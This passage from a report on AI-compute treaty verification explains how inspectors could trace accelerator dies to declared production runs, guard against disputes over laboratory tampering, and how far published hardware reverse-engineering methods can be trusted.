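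| Does the circuit match the declared design? | Images of every layer of one die | Design files or a genuine reference die |
| Who assembled the package? | Joints, underfill and molding compound | Reference packages, or the assembler's records |
| Which wafer did the die come from? | The die's ID | The manufacturer's records |
| Did the die come from a declared run? | Only its ID | Complete and honest production records |
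| How many more dies did the factory make? | None | Production records, and evidence from staff and suppliers |

An inspector cannot tell from an opened package whether a genuine die came from a declared production run. The only useful clue is the die's ID, which the inspector can read in the first step, before destroying anything. The ID is not proof, because a factory that hides a production run also chooses the IDs of the hidden dies.

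Employees may be a better source of evidence than the chips themselves. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a company would normally know about a change to a chip's masks, because it needs several layers of approval. Extra wafers of an approved design don't need new masks, so they wouldn't go through those approvals. Baker and colleagues also suggest tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, so that inspectors could notice a chip with no recorded history wherever they find it.

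### If the inspected side blames the laboratory

If the laboratory finds a logic die from a foundry that the inspected government denies using, the government could reply that the laboratory planted the die or damaged it so badly that the result is meaningless.

If a scan made before the opening, with both sides present, shows a crack, the opening did not cause it. A crack that doesn't appear in the scan may still predate the opening, because neither X-rays nor ultrasound finds every crack. Few cracks matter for questions of origin, since a broken die still has the same transistors. Damage is more serious if it destroyed a code, or if the dispute is about whether someone had removed the memory from another package.

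To guard against a claim that the laboratory planted a die, both sides should read the IDs where the inspector collects the packages, seal the container, and read the IDs again at the laboratory. Matching IDs make a swap on the way unlikely. Nobody can repeat that check once milling starts, so a representative of the inspected side should watch every step. This has a precedent in nuclear arms control, where, as Baker and colleagues note, representatives of the inspected country accompany inspectors continuously. A witness can see which sample goes into a microscope but can't easily tell whether the image on the screen is authentic, so the laboratory should give both sides the original image files as the instrument produces them.

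A second laboratory can repeat much of the analysis on the unopened side of each package. If the logic die there has the same transistors and layout as the first, the first laboratory could have faked its result only by planting two dies in a package that both parties had already scanned. A different result wouldn't prove fraud, because the dies in a package, particularly the memory, can have different origins. The second laboratory should scan the unopened side again before opening it, since milling the other side may have bent or cracked it.

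Retained halves can't settle a dispute over a code that existed only on the die the laboratory destroyed, so both sides have to rely on photographs and witnesses for that. They also can't settle a claim by the government that someone swapped the entire package before the first scan. Both sides can check that claim only against the seals, IDs and custody records from the place of collection.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware used to verify treaties should make tampering evident, and that requiring it to make tampering impossible is too high a standard. The same reasoning applies to the container for the retained halves, which doesn't have to resist a determined government as long as both sides can tell if someone has opened it.

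The choice of laboratory also affects the credibility of the result. Ilhan and colleagues favor neutral bodies. Baker and colleagues agree that an inspected country may find a third party easier to trust, but add that a third party may take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. If the finding remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification and investigating further before taking stronger measures such as partial penalties.

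### How far published methods can be relied on

An inspected government can also dispute the method itself. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, the reconstruction of a circuit from a finished chip or its configuration data. Only 31 papers reported public artifacts, meaning code, images or other data that researchers could reuse. Two of those papers shared an artifact, so the team had 30 to test, and it reproduced the main results of seven papers.

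Only 18 of the 187 papers had available artifacts, working tools and results that could be tested, and seven of those 18 (39 percent) succeeded. Those seven are 4 percent of all the papers, but this doesn't show that the other 96 percent are unreliable, because most of the failures were due to missing data or evaluation tools. The survey shows that outsiders can't check most of this work, which is a serious weakness in evidence meant to persuade a rival government.

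The published research also lags behind current chips. Most of the papers that named a process dealt with chips between 180 and 28 nm. Four covered chips with fin-shaped transistors, and none covered the newer gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel. TSMC uses gate-all-around transistors in its N2 process, which makes the compute dies of AMD's MI455X. Commercial firms such as TechInsights can analyze much newer chips than most academics do, but they keep most of their methods and data private. Karadağ and colleagues point out that this secrecy often forces a government agency to take a contractor's results on trust.

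The survey by Karadağ and colleagues covers package opening only briefly. It reports that researchers remove most plastic packages with acid, which is a poor choice for an accelerator full of copper and solder. The best evidence on the milling and plasma steps in the example comes from chipmakers and equipment companies, which rarely publish failure rates. Karadağ and colleagues also warn that perfectly reconstructing a circuit requires several samples of the same chip. Two packages should be enough to measure transistors and read codes, but probably not to prove that a die contains no hidden circuit.

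Governments could test the methods before they need them. A neutral body could buy accelerators with well-documented histories, hide those histories from two laboratories, and ask each laboratory to identify the dies. The trial would have to be fairly large to be convincing, because a laboratory that identified all 20 of 20 packages correctly could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 14 percent.
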